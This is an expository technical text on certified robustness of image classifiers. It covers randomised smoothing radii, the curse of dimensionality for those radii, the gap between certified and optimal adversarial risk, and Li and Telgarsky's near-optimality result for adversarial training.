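Verifiers and interval bounds depend on a network's internal structure. Randomised smoothing needs only its labels, so it works for a network of any size. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the network to label each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise in each feature is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed classifier is

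$$g(x) = \text{the label } c \text{ that maximises } P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the most likely label has probability $p_1$ and the second most likely has probability $p_2$. By a result of Cohen and colleagues, which *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) restates, no change with a Euclidean length below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

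can alter the smoothed label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$.

The worst case is a network with a flat boundary between the two labels. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary. An attacker who moves the image that far towards the boundary splits the copies evenly, and moving it any further changes the majority label. With any other boundary that gives the same 90%, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

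One has to estimate the probabilities from samples. With 100,000 noisy copies and a permitted error probability of 0.1%, one can conclude only that $p_1$ is at least 0.99993, even if every copy receives the same label. This limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$, and *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) gives a similar figure of about $4\sigma$. Reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies per image.

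Unlike a verifier's certificate, this one holds only with high probability, so certifying 10,000 images at this level could produce about ten false certificates. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still be easy to fool, so the operator has to label every incoming image by majority vote.

### Smoothing with many features

The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With a million features, this is $1{,}000\sigma$, but the certificate covers at most about $4\sigma$. The network has to recognise images after a large random change so that the smoothed classifier can resist a much smaller deliberate one.

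This matters most when a class occupies a small region. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) works through examples in which the largest certifiable radius shrinks as features are added. Suppose the network gives an image the right label only within a distance of 1. Noise longer than that takes most copies outside the region, so $\sigma$ can't be much above $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.18 with 30 features and 0.018 with 3,072. With 3,072 features, a radius of $4\sigma$ is therefore at most about 0.07, although the image is safe up to a distance of 1.

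The number of features also matters when the limit applies to each feature separately. Changing every feature by $\varepsilon$ gives a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the radius has to be divided by $\sqrt{d}$ to get the certified change per feature. A radius of 0.32 then covers changes of about 1.5/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.2/255 on colour images with 224 × 224 pixels. Other noise distributions don't help much because, according to *Curse of Dimensionality*, the largest change per feature that can be certified shrinks at the same rate for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across features.

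In randomized smoothing, the certified Euclidean radius shrinks as the number of features $d$ grows only if the noise level $\sigma$ has to shrink, as it does for small class regions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on the radius that is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ and concludes that the radius diminishes as $d$ grows. But the bound also contains the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, and for Gaussian noise the ball's radius grows like $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The two factors cancel, leaving a limit of roughly $5\sigma$ for any $d$.

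The limits may also be specific to certificates that use only $p_1$ and $p_2$. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites work that gets larger radii by also measuring how these probabilities vary as the image changes.

### A certified network may not be the best one

Let $R(\theta)$ be the adversarial risk of a network with weights $\theta$, and let $U(\theta)$ be an upper bound from a certificate. For the trained weights $\hat\theta$,

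$$\min_\theta R(\theta) \;\le\; R(\hat\theta) \;\le\; U(\hat\theta)$$

Like RAD's training loss, a certificate gives an upper bound on the minimum risk but no lower bound. An attack gives a lower bound on $R(\hat\theta)$, but another network might have a much lower risk, so this isn't a lower bound on the minimum. To get a lower bound on the minimum, the learner would have to find the weights with the lowest attack loss and prove that no other weights have a lower one, which gradient training doesn't do.

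On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet's certificates prove that some classifier labels at least 40.39% of the test images correctly under every permitted change. The record of 75.28% is only an upper bound on one network's accuracy under those changes, so neither result rules out another classifier that reaches 90%.

The earlier matching bound applies to every classifier, but it depends on pairs of images from different classes that the attacker can make identical. At this limit, the attacker can do this only if no colour value differs between the two images by more than 16/255, which is probably very rare for photographs of different things.

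If any two training images of different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, a classifier can avoid all errors under attack on the training data by giving each input the label of the nearest training image, with distance measured by the largest difference in any colour value. This works because an altered image is always within 8/255 of its original and further than that from every image of another class. The classifier may still do badly on new photographs, so for unrestricted classifiers the useful question is how low the risk on future data can be.

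### A proof of near-optimality

In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (ICLR 2023), Li and Telgarsky prove that adversarial training can come arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial risk on future data that any classifier can achieve (apart from technical exceptions), not just networks of the same kind. The result holds for any data distribution, even with wrong labels, and for many kinds of permitted changes by the attacker.

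Training changes only the weights going into the network's single layer of $m$ ReLU units. At every step, an oracle supplies the worst permitted change to each training example. Training stops once the weights have moved a certain distance from their random starting values. Within that distance, the network's output is close to a linear function of its weights, so the loss is almost convex.

The proof first shows that gradient descent does almost as well on the training data as any reference network near the starting point. It then shows that, for networks this close to the starting point, the risk on future data is close to the risk on the training data. Because the reference network can approximate the best possible classifier, the trained network's risk is also close to optimal.

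These results use the logistic loss, and a low loss doesn't always mean few errors. Li and Telgarsky give an example with two inputs that have opposite labels, where the attacker can turn each input into the other. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time. A classifier whose scores for the two inputs have the correct signs but are very close to zero is wrong every time under attack, although its loss is almost the lowest possible. Li and Telgarsky show that replacing the zero threshold with a suitable one solves this problem.

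The assumptions are far from current practice in several ways:

- Training uses optimal attacks. For ReLU networks, finding them is NP-hard in general, and Li and Telgarsky leave open whether PGD would be enough.
- The weights stay near their starting values. Practitioners also stop adversarial training early, to avoid overfitting, but probably much later than the proof requires.
- The network must be narrow compared with the amount of data. One setting in the paper uses $\sqrt{n}$ units for $n$ examples, or about 224 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust, and the record holders are very large.
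- The result covers two classes and one hidden layer.

The number of examples needed also depends on how complicated a near-optimal classifier is. Li and Telgarsky prove that this complexity is finite but not that it is small, and their stopping rule assumes that the learner knows its value. They suggest using separate validation data to choose the stopping point instead. The result doesn't conflict with the $\Sigma_2^P$-hardness of robust training, because the oracle solves the attacker's half of the problem and there is no limit on how much data and time the rest may take.
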